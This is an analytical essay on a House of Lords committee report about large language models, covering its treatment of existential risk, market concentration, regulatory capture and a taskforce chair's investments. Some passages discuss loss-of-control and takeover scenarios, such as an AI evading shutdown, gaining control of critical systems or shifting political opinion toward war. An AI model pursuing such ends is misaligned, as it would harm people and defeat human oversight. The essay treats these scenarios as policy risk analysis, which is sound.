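The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee was much more dismissive of concerns about existential risk, a threat to human life worldwide, in its executive summary than in the full chapter. In the summary, it called "wider concerns" about this risk exaggerated and told policymakers not to let them distract from more immediate priorities. The chapter covers the subject in paragraphs 149 to 155, which do not use the word "exaggerated". There the committee wrote that the threat was "highly disputed", that there was no consensus about its long-term likelihood, and that it hoped concern would decline as people understood the technology better.

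The committee hoped that concern about existential risk would decline, but it did not establish that concern was already too high. To do that, it needed a rough estimate of the danger and of how large the worried people thought it was. It gave neither, and it did not say whose concerns it meant. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1% this century is concerned, and so is someone who thinks extinction nearly certain. An argument that refutes the second view may not count against the first.

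The government had been more careful. *Frontier AI*, its discussion paper for the 2023 safety summit, said that some experts "believe that some of these risks are overstated". The committee cited the paper several times, but in its summary it presented these experts' opinion as its own finding. SCL, which covers technology law, repeated the line that "apocalyptic concerns" were exaggerated.

In the committee's baseline scenario, governments and companies gradually build highly intelligent AI into important systems to gain a political, economic or military advantage, and people then lose control of it. People might hand over more and more decisions to systems they no longer understand, or the AI might pursue goals that conflict with human welfare. The committee's risk table stops at "catastrophic", so it has no level for this outcome. To indicate the scale, the committee cited estimates of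 2 to 5 billion deaths from an uncontrolled nuclear war between superpowers and more than 7 billion from a biological disaster that caused extinction (paragraph 150). It therefore accepted that the harm could be close to the worst possible, but had doubts about how likely it was.

### What the witnesses said

In paragraph 151 the committee quoted Phil Blunsom, chief scientist of the LLM firm Cohere, as saying that he did "not see a strong existential risk from large language models", but it left out the end of his sentence. The committee's transcript for 19 September 2023 shows that he was comparing LLMs with nuclear proliferation and climate change, and saw no risk that called for a national response on that level. Lesser dangers can still deserve attention. Blunsom had also just declined to go through all the existential risks that AI in general might pose, so his answer covers only LLMs.

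Stuart Russell called LLMs "a piece of the puzzle" and said that working out where the piece fitted would be a very big step towards superintelligent systems. In paragraph 152 the committee reported his view that LLMs still lacked some abilities, such as making and carrying out long-term plans, which an AI would probably need to overcome human resistance. It left out his next point, that many research groups were trying to fix this and "making rapid progress", and his colleagues' five-year warning. These omissions were important because the limits of LLMs are reassuring only for as long as they last.

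Baroness Stowell asked Russell what an existential risk would look like. He began with the best-known answer, an AI that pursues a goal to its logical conclusion and, for example, uses up the oxygen in the atmosphere. He also described a danger that would not need a single superintelligent machine. Simple learning algorithms that set prices in a competitive market will learn to collude without communicating, though nobody designed them to. Russell thought AI systems that talk to hundreds of millions of people might shift political opinion in a similarly unplanned way. They might slowly make Western countries and China more hostile to each other until a nuclear war began, and nobody would know why. Lord Griffiths told Russell that it had frightened him.

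The committee did not mention this scenario. It stated in paragraph 151 that systems capable of posing existential risks "do not yet exist". That claim is much easier to defend if the risk comes from a superintelligence than if it comes from chatbots that influence opinion. Russell offered the idea as a possibility and gave no evidence that such a shift was happening. Price-fixing algorithms are also weak evidence about what causes wars. Even so, the committee had asked him for a concrete account, and it should have explained why it found this one unconvincing.

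The committee also cited researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, who thought current AI was "meaningfully different" from what a threat to humanity would require. Bean, Kirk and colleagues did write this in *Oxford Internet Institute, University of Oxford—written evidence (LLM0074)*, but the committee left out their condition that concrete present risks were more important "unless further technological advancements are seen" that made existential risk more plausible. They also described three years as a relatively long time in this field, declined to rule out dramatic breakthroughs, and reported that a common method of training models on human feedback had made some models more inclined to seek power. Five of the six authors were doctoral researchers, and the group said its answers did not necessarily represent the institute's position.

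The only figure on timing in this part of the chapter is second-hand. In paragraph 153 the committee wrote that some surveys of "industry respondents" predicted a 10% chance of human-level intelligence by 2035. It cited the summit discussion paper, in which the UK government described surveys of published machine learning researchers whose median respondent gave a chance greater than 10%, and added that critics had questioned the surveys. The change of wording matters because readers might discount forecasts from people in industry, who may have commercial reasons to predict rapid progress. The committee also weakened the sceptics' side by writing that "others" thought such developments unlikely, when officials had written that "many, if not most, other researchers" did not expect AI to match human performance generally within twenty years.

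The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, a longer paper from the same month, shows how widely the estimates varied. Surveys between 2011 and 2022 gave dates from 2040 to 2068 for a 50% chance of human-level AI. Officials also consulted experts on when the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human abilities, would arrive. Their answers ranged from 2025 to 2070, and some said "never".

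None of this evidence includes a probability for an existential disaster, over ten years or any other period, so the committee's ten-year forecast was its own judgement, and a defensible one in early 2024. If the chance of human-level AI by 2035 was a little over 10%, and one such system in ten would escape human control and kill everyone, the chance of disaster by then would be just over 1%. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and one in two would give more than 5%. But the calculation shows that someone could take the surveys seriously and still think a disaster within the decade unlikely, though not that people who worry about a 1% chance of extinction are exaggerating.

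### Planning and agents since 2023

Russell explained to members why planning is so hard for AI. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, could look 60 to 80 moves ahead. But a robot that sends its motors a command every thousandth of a second and looks 70 steps ahead is planning less than a tenth of a second into the future. People avoid this problem by planning in layers. For example, they decide to attend a committee meeting in the House of Lords before they work out which foot to move first. Russell said that an AI that could plan this way would be far more useful and far more dangerous.

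An AI agent that works on a computer avoids part of the problem, because a single step can be a whole command or a program it has written. Even so, officials wrote in the summit discussion paper that the agents of 2023 struggled with most tasks, often got stuck in loops and could not correct themselves.

Models improved quickly. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they completed just over 10% of apprentice-level hacking tasks in early 2024, at about the time the committee reported, and half by the time of the trends report. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete tasks typically requiring more than ten years of human experience. The institute thought this trend could plausibly lead, in the coming years, to abilities widely accepted as AGI. Hacking tests in late 2026 went further, with models working their way through a defended network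 for many hours.

The condition that Bean and colleagues set has therefore been at least partly met, and anyone who quotes their reassurance should now include that condition. The ability that Russell singled out in 2023 now exists in a limited form, but overcoming human resistance would mean dealing for months with people who notice what is happening and change their plans.

In its 2023 paper on future risks, the UK government said that to pose an existential threat, AI systems would have to outpace the measures against them, gain control over critical systems and avoid being switched off. The hacking results are mainly evidence about control of critical systems, and provide much less evidence about whether people could still turn the AI off.

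Some still defend Blunsom's view of LLMs, as in the University of Bath's *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity* (2025). One argument for it was already in the 2023 paper. Some experts thought that abilities which seemed to emerge in larger models could come from following instructions and matching patterns in the training data. If so, there would be less reason to expect sudden new abilities. This is a serious argument about how models work, but it is less reassuring about what they can do, because a network that an agent has broken into is just as insecure if the agent was matching patterns.

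### What the committee's probability words mean

In paragraph 154, the committee saw a "remote chance" of existential risks materialising. It thought it "almost certain" that they would not materialise within three years and "highly likely" that they would not within the next decade. British intelligence analysts give these phrases agreed meanings so that ministers understand them roughly as the analysts intended. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the scale, known as the Probability Yardstick.

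| Phrase | Approximate probability | How the committee used it for existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0% to 5% | That the risk materialises at all |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% | |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% | |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% | |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% | That it does *not* materialise within ten years |
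| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% | That it does *not* materialise within three years |

The committee did not cite the yardstick in its chapter on risk, so the link is an inference, though a fairly strong one. The committee took its table of impacts from the National Risk Register, which uses this yardstick for its percentages, according to The Record, a news site that covers cyber security. The scale also includes the phrase "realistic possibility", which the committee used elsewhere for a sudden leap in AI abilities. But the committee's verdict that catastrophes were "not likely" does not match any band, so it may have used the scale's vocabulary without its percentages.

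If the numbers do apply, the forecast is inconsistent. An 80% to 90% chance that something will not happen within ten years leaves a 10% to 20% chance that it will, and the chance that it ever happens must be at least as high. But a "remote chance" is at most about 5%. The three-year forecast is consistent with a remote chance, since "almost certain" leaves up to 5%.

The committee probably didn't believe that the chance of an existential disaster by 2034 was between 10% and 20%, since it called concern about such a disaster exaggerated. More likely, members felt less sure about ten years than about three and chose a weaker phrase to show it. Intelligence analysts use the yardstick for how likely an event is, and a separate rating of high, moderate or low confidence for how sound the basis of the estimate is. The committee could have written that an existential disaster within a decade was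 a remote chance, and that it had low confidence in this because the evidence was thin and the technology was changing quickly. Ministers would then have known that the estimate was low but that new evidence could easily change it.

### Why likelihood alone is a poor way to rank risks

The committee wanted ministers to prioritise "more limited immediate risks", largely because these were more likely. A common alternative is to rank risks by expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. The two methods can rank the same risks in opposite orders. The example below uses invented probabilities. In it, the near-term harm would kill 200 people, the most that the committee's "moderate" level allows, and the existential disaster would kill all of the roughly 68 million people in the UK.

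| Risk | Chance in a year | UK deaths if it happens | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term harm | 1 in 2 | 200 | 100 |
| Existential disaster, higher estimate | 1 in 100,000 | 68 million | 680 |
| Existential disaster, lower estimate | 1 in 10 million | 68 million | About 7 |

On the higher estimate, the near-term harm is 50,000 times as likely as the existential disaster but has less than a sixth of its expected deaths. The higher estimate also matches a threshold that British officials have used for the National Security Risk Assessment. A risk generally qualified if there was evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that it would happen in the next year, according to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). Planners who include risks that improbable have already accepted that severity can make up for a low likelihood.

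This method is unreliable because the two estimates for the existential disaster differ by a factor of 100, nobody can say which is closer to the truth, and the choice between them reverses the ranking. The two risks would tie if the existential disaster had a chance of about 1 in 680,000. Anyone who wants to win an argument about priorities can invent a tiny probability and multiply it by the whole population. The UK government acknowledged in its paper on future risks that quantitative forecasts often overestimate or underestimate technological progress and may draw on narrow pools of expertise. It added that surveys about when AI abilities will arrive can suffer from small samples, poor design and a biased choice of respondents.

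This objection is a good reason not to base a budget on such a calculation, but it doesn't support the claim that concerns are exaggerated. Someone who distrusts every estimate of the danger has no grounds for calling the worried people's estimates too high. Researchers can also examine the question without starting from a made-up number. In *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, Baum (2024) applied risk analysis to the possibility that LLMs would do something like take over the world and kill everyone.

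Another objection is that a government should care less about the size of a risk than about how much of it a given sum would remove. Suppose one programme would prevent a tenth of the near-term deaths in the table, or ten a year. The same money spent on existential risk would have to cut the higher estimate by about 1.5% to do as much good. In 2024 nobody knew which measures would achieve that, or whether any would, so a sceptic could accept the higher estimate and still spend the money on fraud and cyber attacks. The best reply is that a government needs research to find out which measures work, and that research costs little compared with the potential loss. The argument therefore supports a modest research budget rather than neglect or a crash programme.

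### What safety researchers made of the report

Safety researchers seem to have published little in direct reply to the committee. Much of the early coverage came from lawyers, trade publications and the general press, and most of it repeated the committee's own summary. The clearest public challenge to paragraph 154 came from a politician, Lord Strasburger, in the Lords debate of November 2024. Any account of how the field regarded the report therefore has to rely on general arguments about AI risk that researchers made on other occasions, not on reviews of the report itself.

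Safety researchers could agree with much of the report. The committee called existential concerns exaggerated in its executive summary, but in the same passage it called for mandatory safety tests of the most powerful models and described reliance on voluntary commitments from a few firms as "naïve". It also wanted warning indicators and systems that are safe by design. Russell had asked for much the same at the hearing. OpenAI told the committee that scientific measurement of the risks from advanced systems was "still nascent". Chris Anley of the cyber security firm NCC Group, who was much less alarmed than Russell, also thought governments should discuss when to stop treating AI as a product and start treating it as an offensive capability, subject to treaties and export controls.

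Expert opinion has since moved closer to the committee's view on enforcement, but further from its view of how serious the danger is. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk a 10% or greater chance of causing a catastrophe if current trends continued. The full study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), specifies that these estimates cover the next five years. Even with countermeasures the experts considered pragmatic, they put five risks above 10%, including dangerous AI capabilities and the use of AI in weapons and cyber attacks. The experts concluded that voluntary action by developers needed to be backed by rules and enforcement.

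These figures are much higher than any in the committee's chapter, but they measure something else. The study defined a catastrophe as an event that caused more than a million deaths, $100 billion of damage or the collapse of democratic norms, so an event could qualify on financial damage alone without killing anyone. The results therefore can't be compared with the committee's forecast of existential risk. People who already think AI is dangerous may also be more willing to take part in such a study. Still, the results suggest that serious concern about very large harms is common among people who work on the subject.

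The main disagreement is about what to do while the danger remains uncertain. The committee asked the government to "monitor all eventualities" (paragraph 155). Russell wanted developers to prove that a system was safe before releasing it because, he told members, people were creating systems more powerful than themselves "and expecting to have power over them for ever". Monitoring is a sensible policy for a danger that builds slowly and can be reversed. Existential harm is irreversible by definition, so monitoring helps only if the warning comes early enough to act on. The committee itself had identified an "intelligence blind spot", which meant the government could not yet do the monitoring on which the committee's reassurance depended.

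### Do existential concerns distract from present harms?

The committee wrote that "several stakeholders" thought concern about existential risk was a distraction, and its footnotes name three. Arnav Joshi, a lawyer at Clifford Chance, and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, said it drew effort away from more immediate risks. The company Kairoi said it drew attention away from the opportunities. Three sources are few for a formal conclusion, and one of them had a financial stake. The claim is also separate from the summary's verdict that the concern is exaggerated, since an accurate concern can also distract people.

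In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim that existential warnings distract the public from AI's immediate harms. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then answered questions about their concerns. If the claim is right, those who read about catastrophe should have become less worried about matters such as bias and misinformation.

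The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms, which remained the greater worry. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes cautiously concluded that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

The result persuaded some people and confirmed what others already thought. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had sat on the review panel for the government's summit paper, responded by saying publicly that he had been wrong about the distraction argument, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He noted that the experiments measured the opinions of individuals, not the campaigning groups that influence policy, but he thought the fear of distraction had proved unfounded for those groups too. Since President Biden's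 executive order on AI in 2023, campaigners on AI safety and on AI ethics had often benefited from each other's work, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Narayanan's remarks in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a general essay rather than a response to the committee. He argues that most measures against one kind of AI harm help with the others or leave them unaffected, except when they compete for a fixed pool of money. He also suspects that if either concern harms the other, concern about AI ethics harms work on existential risk, because disputes over ethics had made the word "safety" toxic to the American administration. A commenter on the essay noted that the experiments do not rule this out, since they showed only that existential warnings do not reduce concern about present harms.

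Some evidence supports a milder version of the committee's worry. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public engagement because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and see no connection to their own lives. Concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. Hoes and Gilardi likewise find that people worry more about immediate harms. A campaigner who uses a minute on television to warn of extinction may therefore waste an opportunity, even if the warning doesn't make anyone less worried about other things.

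Neither study can show what happens to ministers' attention, which was the committee's real concern. Survey respondents can worry more about everything at once, but ministers have limited time and officials. The time Angela McLean's officials spent on the safety summit is some evidence that existential risk displaced other work, but the summit also covered misuse by criminals and terrorists, so not all of that time can be attributed to existential risk.

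Russell's evidence to the committee is a good counterexample. He had spoken about extinction more vividly than any other witness that afternoon, but when Baroness Harding asked him about immediate risks, he said that disinformation had been first on his list. When Baroness Featherstone asked what the government should do, he named a ban on machines impersonating people first, then a ban on certain deepfakes, and then his red lines on dangers such as self-copying. He also credited the open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause in training more powerful models, with drawing governments' attention to AI in general. If he was right, a warning that many people thought exaggerated helped to draw ministers' attention to the ordinary harms as well.

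## Market concentration and regulatory capture

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee doubted the warnings about existential risk partly because of who was making them. Closing the Lords debate on the report in November 2024, Baroness Stowell said that AI had been subject to "quite a significant power struggle". She said members had needed to notice where each message came from so that they did not end up helping power to concentrate. In chapter 3 of its report (paragraphs 29 to 57), the committee set out its worry that a few companies might come to dominate the market for LLMs and might then shape the rules so that nobody could challenge them.

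### Why there may be few winners

A company that wants to build a leading LLM needs computing power, data and skilled researchers. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, reviewed foundation models in September 2023, and the committee reprinted the CMA's diagram of the supply chain. When different companies train, customise and sell a model, a company that controls an early stage can set prices and terms for the companies that depend on it.

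Cost is the most obvious barrier to entry. The committee used a forecast that a leading model could cost up to $3 billion, and few companies can risk that on a product that may be out of date within a year. Data could become another barrier, because a shortage of good public text would favour companies that already hold large collections of their own or can afford to license others.

A start-up without its own data centres has to rent computing power, often from a company that sells or has a stake in a competing model. Amazon, Microsoft and Google were the three largest cloud providers. Microsoft backed OpenAI, Amazon and Google had deals with Anthropic, and Google owned Google DeepMind.

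Early success can then lead to more success, because a popular model brings its developer money to build the next one and feedback to improve the current one. The committee thought a few of the largest models might power many smaller ones (paragraph 27).

At the first hearing of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, Ben Brooks of Stability AI warned that AI might become as concentrated as the rest of the digital economy, which he said had "one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud computing providers". He was simplifying, since smaller rivals exist in all three markets, but he may have understated the concentration in cloud computing. The Competition and Markets Authority found in 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of British spending on cloud services, with Google a distant third.

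Neil Lawrence of Cambridge drew a more hopeful lesson from the early internet, when open-source software had allowed companies such as Google to compete with Microsoft. He thought the big technology companies now wanted closed systems to avoid being disrupted themselves. But Google later became the one search engine on Brooks's list, so openness can help a newcomer compete without stopping it from dominating later.

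The same hearing produced some evidence against the committee's fear. Ian Hogarth said that GPT-3 was the only model of its size when OpenAI trained it, and that there must now be more than 100. He expected about ten models on the scale of GPT-4 by the middle of 2024. Computing was getting cheaper, so matching an older model cost less, even as leading the field cost more. Such a market can have very few companies building the most advanced models and many others close behind.

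How much market concentration matters depends on whether customers need the best model. Brooks told members that most uses would need only small models, which a business could inspect and adapt without "giving your data away" to a company on the other side of the world. His employer made such models, but his argument has held up fairly well. The best open models have stayed within months of the best closed ones, which limits what closed developers can charge for ordinary work. This competition limits the leading developers' power much less in fields such as hacking, where a few months' advantage may matter a great deal.

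The committee called the level of competition "uncertain" and noted that many leading laboratories had started outside the big technology companies. It was more definite that concentration would give the winning companies unprecedented power over people's access to information (paragraph 5), and that a market relying on a few closed models would have single points of failure (paragraph 33). If thousands of businesses build on one model, a fault in it affects all their products.

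The committee thought British companies would gain most from a mixture of open and closed models, because the UK had "particular strengths in mid-tier businesses" (paragraph 40). It did not explain the phrase. If it meant medium-sized companies, the claim conflicts with the committee's own chart, which shows that only 262 of the UK's 3,170 AI companies (8%) were medium-sized and 88% were small or tiny. The claim makes better sense if "mid-tier" refers to companies that adapt other people's models. The recommendation holds either way, because small companies are even less able than medium-sized ones to train a large model themselves.

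### Competition as an explicit aim

The CMA already had a duty to promote competition, so when the committee asked for competition to be an explicit policy objective (paragraph 41), it was mainly addressing officials who write rules on other matters. An official drafting a safety standard, for example, would have to consider whether a company with ten employees could meet it, and how the market would change if it could not.

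The committee did not take sides between open and closed models, but it wanted to make sure that new rules did not "stifle low-risk open access model providers". Microsoft and Google wanted more guardrails on powerful open models for security reasons. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, warned against exempting open models from obligations that others had to meet. OpenUK, which represents the open technology industry, compared open technologies to cars and lorries, which are both vehicles but need different rules. The committee left "low-risk" for others to define, so all of these organisations could have accepted its wording and still disagreed about which models it protected.

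The committee also left out the risk that competition could make models less safe. Hogarth had described a race between companies and countries to build very powerful systems. A developer with four close rivals has more reason to shorten its safety tests than one that is two years ahead, so encouraging more competitors at the front of the field could increase this risk. The objection applies less to competition among the smaller companies that build products on existing models. Baroness Stowell emphasised this kind of competition in the debate, when she said that the largest companies must not be able to "throttle" the disruptive innovators whose products would drive growth.

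### How capture works

The committee focused mainly on ways regulatory capture could happen without anyone behaving corruptly, and paragraph 43 describes three. Companies can lobby for rules that suit them. Officials who don't understand a technology may rely on a narrow pool of experts, most of whom work for the companies concerned. And people who share the same assumptions may stop questioning them, which the committee called groupthink.

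Safety rules can become a barrier to new competitors because many of their costs are the same whatever a company's size. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer must spend £5 million on tests and paperwork before releasing a model. This adds 1% to the costs of a company that spent £500 million on its model, but doubles the costs of a start-up that spent £5 million. The large company may therefore be better off with the rule, even if it complains about it in public.

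Some rules would affect developers of open models more than developers of closed ones, because open developers cannot recall weights they have published. They could not comply with a duty to monitor users or withdraw a dangerous model. Such a rule would remove competitors from the market, but it would also address a real difference in risk between open and closed models. The effect on competition alone therefore cannot show whether the rule's proponents were protecting the public or their profits.

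The committee concluded that the risk of capture was "real and growing" (paragraph 48). Its evidence was mostly about the conditions for capture. Witnesses stressed how little expertise the public sector had. Technology companies were reportedly paying the salaries of staff in the US Congress who worked on AI policy. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had formed the Frontier Model Forum, and Meta and IBM were backing a rival group, the AI Alliance. The finding is a warning about the future, because the committee gave no example of a company shaping a British rule in its own favour. Such an example would have been hard to find, since the UK had no law specifically on foundation models.

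The committee's remedies suited the less corrupt kinds of regulatory capture. In paragraph 49 it suggested measuring how new policies affected competition, training officials, publishing proposed technical standards for consultation, and "red teaming", in which a group is assigned to attack a plan before anyone adopts it. The Ministry of Defence already used red teaming. When members asked Viscount Camrose what his department was doing, he talked about removing barriers for smaller companies but did not suggest any stronger safeguards.

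### Who made the accusation

Much of the testimony about capture came from parties with something to gain. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned of a "government-protected cartel" that would use speculative claims about risk to escape competition. Companies in its portfolio would have saved money if ministers had believed this and dropped their plans for safety rules. OpenUK's members had a similar interest. The footnote to the committee's opening claim of "mounting concern" cites both organisations, the technology company Nquiring Minds, and Lawrence.

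Lawrence had the least obvious stake of the four. He held an academic chair named after DeepMind and had worked for Amazon, so his connections were to the companies he was criticising. He was describing a dilemma, but paragraph 46 quotes only his warning of "a very serious danger of regulatory capture". It omits the rest of the sentence, in which he said there were "serious and important points around security" and the use of these models by bad actors.

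The footnote also cites a news story whose headline reports the reply of Google DeepMind's head, who called Meta's criticisms "preposterous". The committee left his reply out of the text, though including it would have been fairer to the companies under suspicion. Its other source in paragraph 46 was the Open Markets Institute, an American group that had no product to sell but whose purpose is to campaign against monopolies.

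The committee saw the self-interest of the companies that warned about danger more clearly than that of the investors who dismissed it. If a safety rule would cost an investor money, the investor's claim that the rule is a plot by competitors deserves as much suspicion as a competitor's claim that the rule is essential. A witness with a financial interest can still be right, and the effect of fixed costs doesn't depend on who describes it.

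### Capture that produces too little regulation

The committee worried most about rules that large companies would welcome. Companies can also use their influence to prevent or weaken rules, and many people who study AI policy consider this the greater danger. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. The experts were mainly concerned that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others.

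The interviews also covered how companies exert influence. Agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials think about, came up most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in ten and control of information in nine. Seventeen people can't establish how often any of this happens, and they were giving opinions about American politics. Still, the results partly support the committee, because its complaint that developers had drawn attention towards catastrophic risk and away from copyright and bias describes agenda-setting. The interviews don't support the committee's concentration on safety rules as barriers to entry.

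In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of models costing more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, while Anthropic was more favourable after amendments. The governor vetoed it in September. The opposition is some evidence against the committee's theory that the biggest developers may want such rules to keep others out. It doesn't rule the theory out, because a company might want a barrier to entry and still oppose one that exposed it to expensive lawsuits. But it does show that large developers can prefer no rule to one that applies only to them.

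Baroness Stowell mentioned the Californian bill in the debate two months later. She said that members had heard concerns about it in San Francisco from big technology companies as well as small start-ups. She took this as a reason to be careful with smaller businesses, but did not consider whether the large companies' objections might be an attempt at regulatory capture.

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped to launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support American candidates who favoured light regulation of AI. The committee had quoted Andreessen Horowitz as a critic of corporate influence over AI rules 18 months before the firm became a major funder of such influence.

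### Ian Hogarth's investments

The committee examined one possible conflict of interest in detail. Hogarth had invested in AI companies for years before the government chose him to lead its taskforce in June 2023. At the hearing on 12 September, Baroness Stowell asked how he was managing this. He said that he and Sarah Munby, DSIT's Permanent Secretary (its most senior official), had reviewed every investment and agreed on measures that included selling shares. He admitted there was "some definite lunacy" in giving up valuable holdings to take an unpaid job.

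Baroness Stowell suggested that DSIT publish the steps it had taken, to protect Hogarth as much as anyone else. Hogarth welcomed the idea but thought that, for commercial reasons, it might be better to wait until the sales were complete. Baroness Stowell wrote to Munby on 22 September. Munby replied on 19 October that she and Hogarth had signed a joint statement of the measures, but that she would not publish it because it was commercially sensitive. She offered a meeting instead, and the committee later discussed the matter with her in private. Baroness Stowell wrote to her again on 30 November.

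Munby had a reasonable argument for temporary secrecy. Buyers who know that an investor has to sell can offer less, and shares in private companies are already hard to sell quickly. But this argument applies only until the sales are over. The committee objected that DSIT had set no deadline for confirming that they were over and had told the public too little about what kind of measures it was taking (paragraph 55).

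In paragraph 54 the committee wrote that there was "no suggestion of a link" between Hogarth's investments, his appointment and the government's later turn towards safety. Nobody had alleged such a link to the committee, and its statement was not based on an investigation, which would have required documents it did not have.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology eventually published details of the holdings in *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*. Four companies fell directly within the taskforce's work, and Hogarth sold his stake in a fifth although he did not have to.

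| Company | What it did | What happened to the holding |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Built closed LLMs | Sold |
| Conjecture | Worked on AI safety | Sold |
| Lakera | Made security tools for AI systems | Sold |
| Stability AI | Built open models | Kept, with arrangements to prevent any personal gain |
| Faculty | Provided AI services | Sold, though outside the taskforce's scope |

The sale price was the shares' value in June 2023, when he took the job, so he could not profit from anything that happened afterwards. He also had to stay out of decisions to buy from companies in which he had an interest, and could not pass on inside information. He remained a partner at Plural, a venture capital firm, but agreed to take no part in its decisions about companies within the institute's scope.

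These holdings would have given him mixed incentives. A turn towards safety might have helped Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, but strict rules on open models could have hurt Stability AI. These mixed incentives and the terms of the sale make it less plausible that he was simply trying to enrich himself.

The list is also relevant to the hearing of 12 September, where Brooks, a witness for Stability AI, sat beside Hogarth and told members that his company "particularly" welcomed Hogarth's appointment. A few minutes later, Hogarth discussed his investments and mentioned "some of these companies" without naming any. Nothing suggests that either man acted improperly, and Brooks went on to ask for more support for open models than the taskforce was offering. But a member who knew about the shareholding would have heard Brooks's welcome differently, which is a good practical argument for early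 disclosure.

The committee recommended publishing more about the type of measures in each case and confirming publicly, within six months of an appointment, that they were complete (paragraph 57). If that rule had applied to Hogarth, the deadline would have been December 2023. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) first published *Registers of interest in DSIT* (2024) on 14 October 2024. It added his declaration four days later, 16 months after he started and less than eight weeks before his first term ended.

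On 29 October, Baroness Stowell sent Munby a third letter, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Letter from the Chair to Sarah Munby* (2024). In the Lords debate the next month, she said she was pleased that DSIT had published the conflicts of interest of key senior figures, and called it a good example to others. The committee largely got what it wanted on disclosure, but too late for the public to judge most of Hogarth's first term. His last term ran until December 2025, and Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* lists the post among appointments that have ended.

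### The government's reply

In its April 2024 reply, the government answered the recommendations on competition, capture and conflicts together in three paragraphs. It pointed to the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill, which would give the CMA new powers over large technology companies. It said that everyone joining AISI's research unit had to declare conflicts of interest, which DSIT would manage. It offered no new protection against capture.

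A declaration of interests addresses only a small part of what the committee described. It can show that an adviser owns shares in a developer, but not that all the advisers learned the subject at the same three laboratories, or that officials have stopped asking whether a standard would suit a small company.

Stowell (2024) wrote in her letter of 2 May that protection against capture "needs to go beyond declaring interests". She was disappointed that ministers had made no public commitment to stronger governance. She also repeated the demand on competition in more specific terms, saying that officials should build competition into how they designed and reviewed new policies and standards, and should expose the results to structured criticism from inside and outside government. She warned that even an unfounded impression that policymakers were too close to technology leaders could do lasting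 damage to public trust.

Donelan replied two weeks later that competition and innovation in digital markets were already among the core objectives of the government's Plan for Digital Regulation. That plan dated from 2021, before ChatGPT, and covered digital markets in general, so the committee could still say that nobody had applied the objective to AI. She came closer to the committee's position when she wrote that the government would consider, before passing any law, whether it would unduly dampen innovation and competition. This resembles the test in paragraph 49, but without a published measure or an outside critic.

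On capture, Donelan argued that the government had reduced its dependence on outsiders by hiring its own experts, "without compromising our impartiality". She added that AISI was not a regulator and would not determine regulation. Her first argument is a good one, because an official who has trained large models can recognise a misleading claim about them, and the committee had asked for more technical knowledge in government. But many of the recruits came from leading AI companies and might return to them, and the committee had warned about shared assumptions as well as shared knowledge.

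Her second argument is weaker, because a body can affect regulation without writing it. AISI develops tests that a later law might require, and it has relied on companies to give it voluntary access to their models. Needing that access gives AISI a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, even if no one at AISI has a financial interest in the results.

The new government gave much the same reply. In the Lords debate, Lord Vallance, the Labour science minister, said that innovation required fair and open competition, and he cited the same legislation, which had become law in May 2024. He did not adopt the explicit objective. Baroness Stowell had complained that the technology secretary wanted to treat technology companies as if they were nation states, and had asked for an assurance that the government would "deter bad behaviour by big tech companies, not defer to it". Vallance did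 not respond to that in his speech, but he welcomed more than £10 billion of investment from Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Google and CoreWeave. A government that depends on those companies for its data centres may hesitate to confront them even if they do not lobby it.

### What the competition regulator did

The CMA's 2023 review concluded that a good outcome would need "a range of models pushing at the frontier", both open and closed, but did not predict that this would happen. By 11 April 2024 the CMA was more worried, and in an update it described a web of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. It was concerned that companies controlling inputs such as chips might restrict access to them, that companies with popular products might steer customers towards their own AI, and that the partnerships could strengthen already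 powerful positions. The government's reply to the committee, dated six days after the update, mentioned only the 2023 review.

The CMA looked at five of these partnerships to decide whether they were mergers that it should investigate.

| Companies | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral AI | May 2024 | Not a merger under UK law |
| Microsoft and Inflection AI | September 2024 | A merger, but no serious threat to competition |
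| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Outside the CMA's powers, because Anthropic's UK business was too small |
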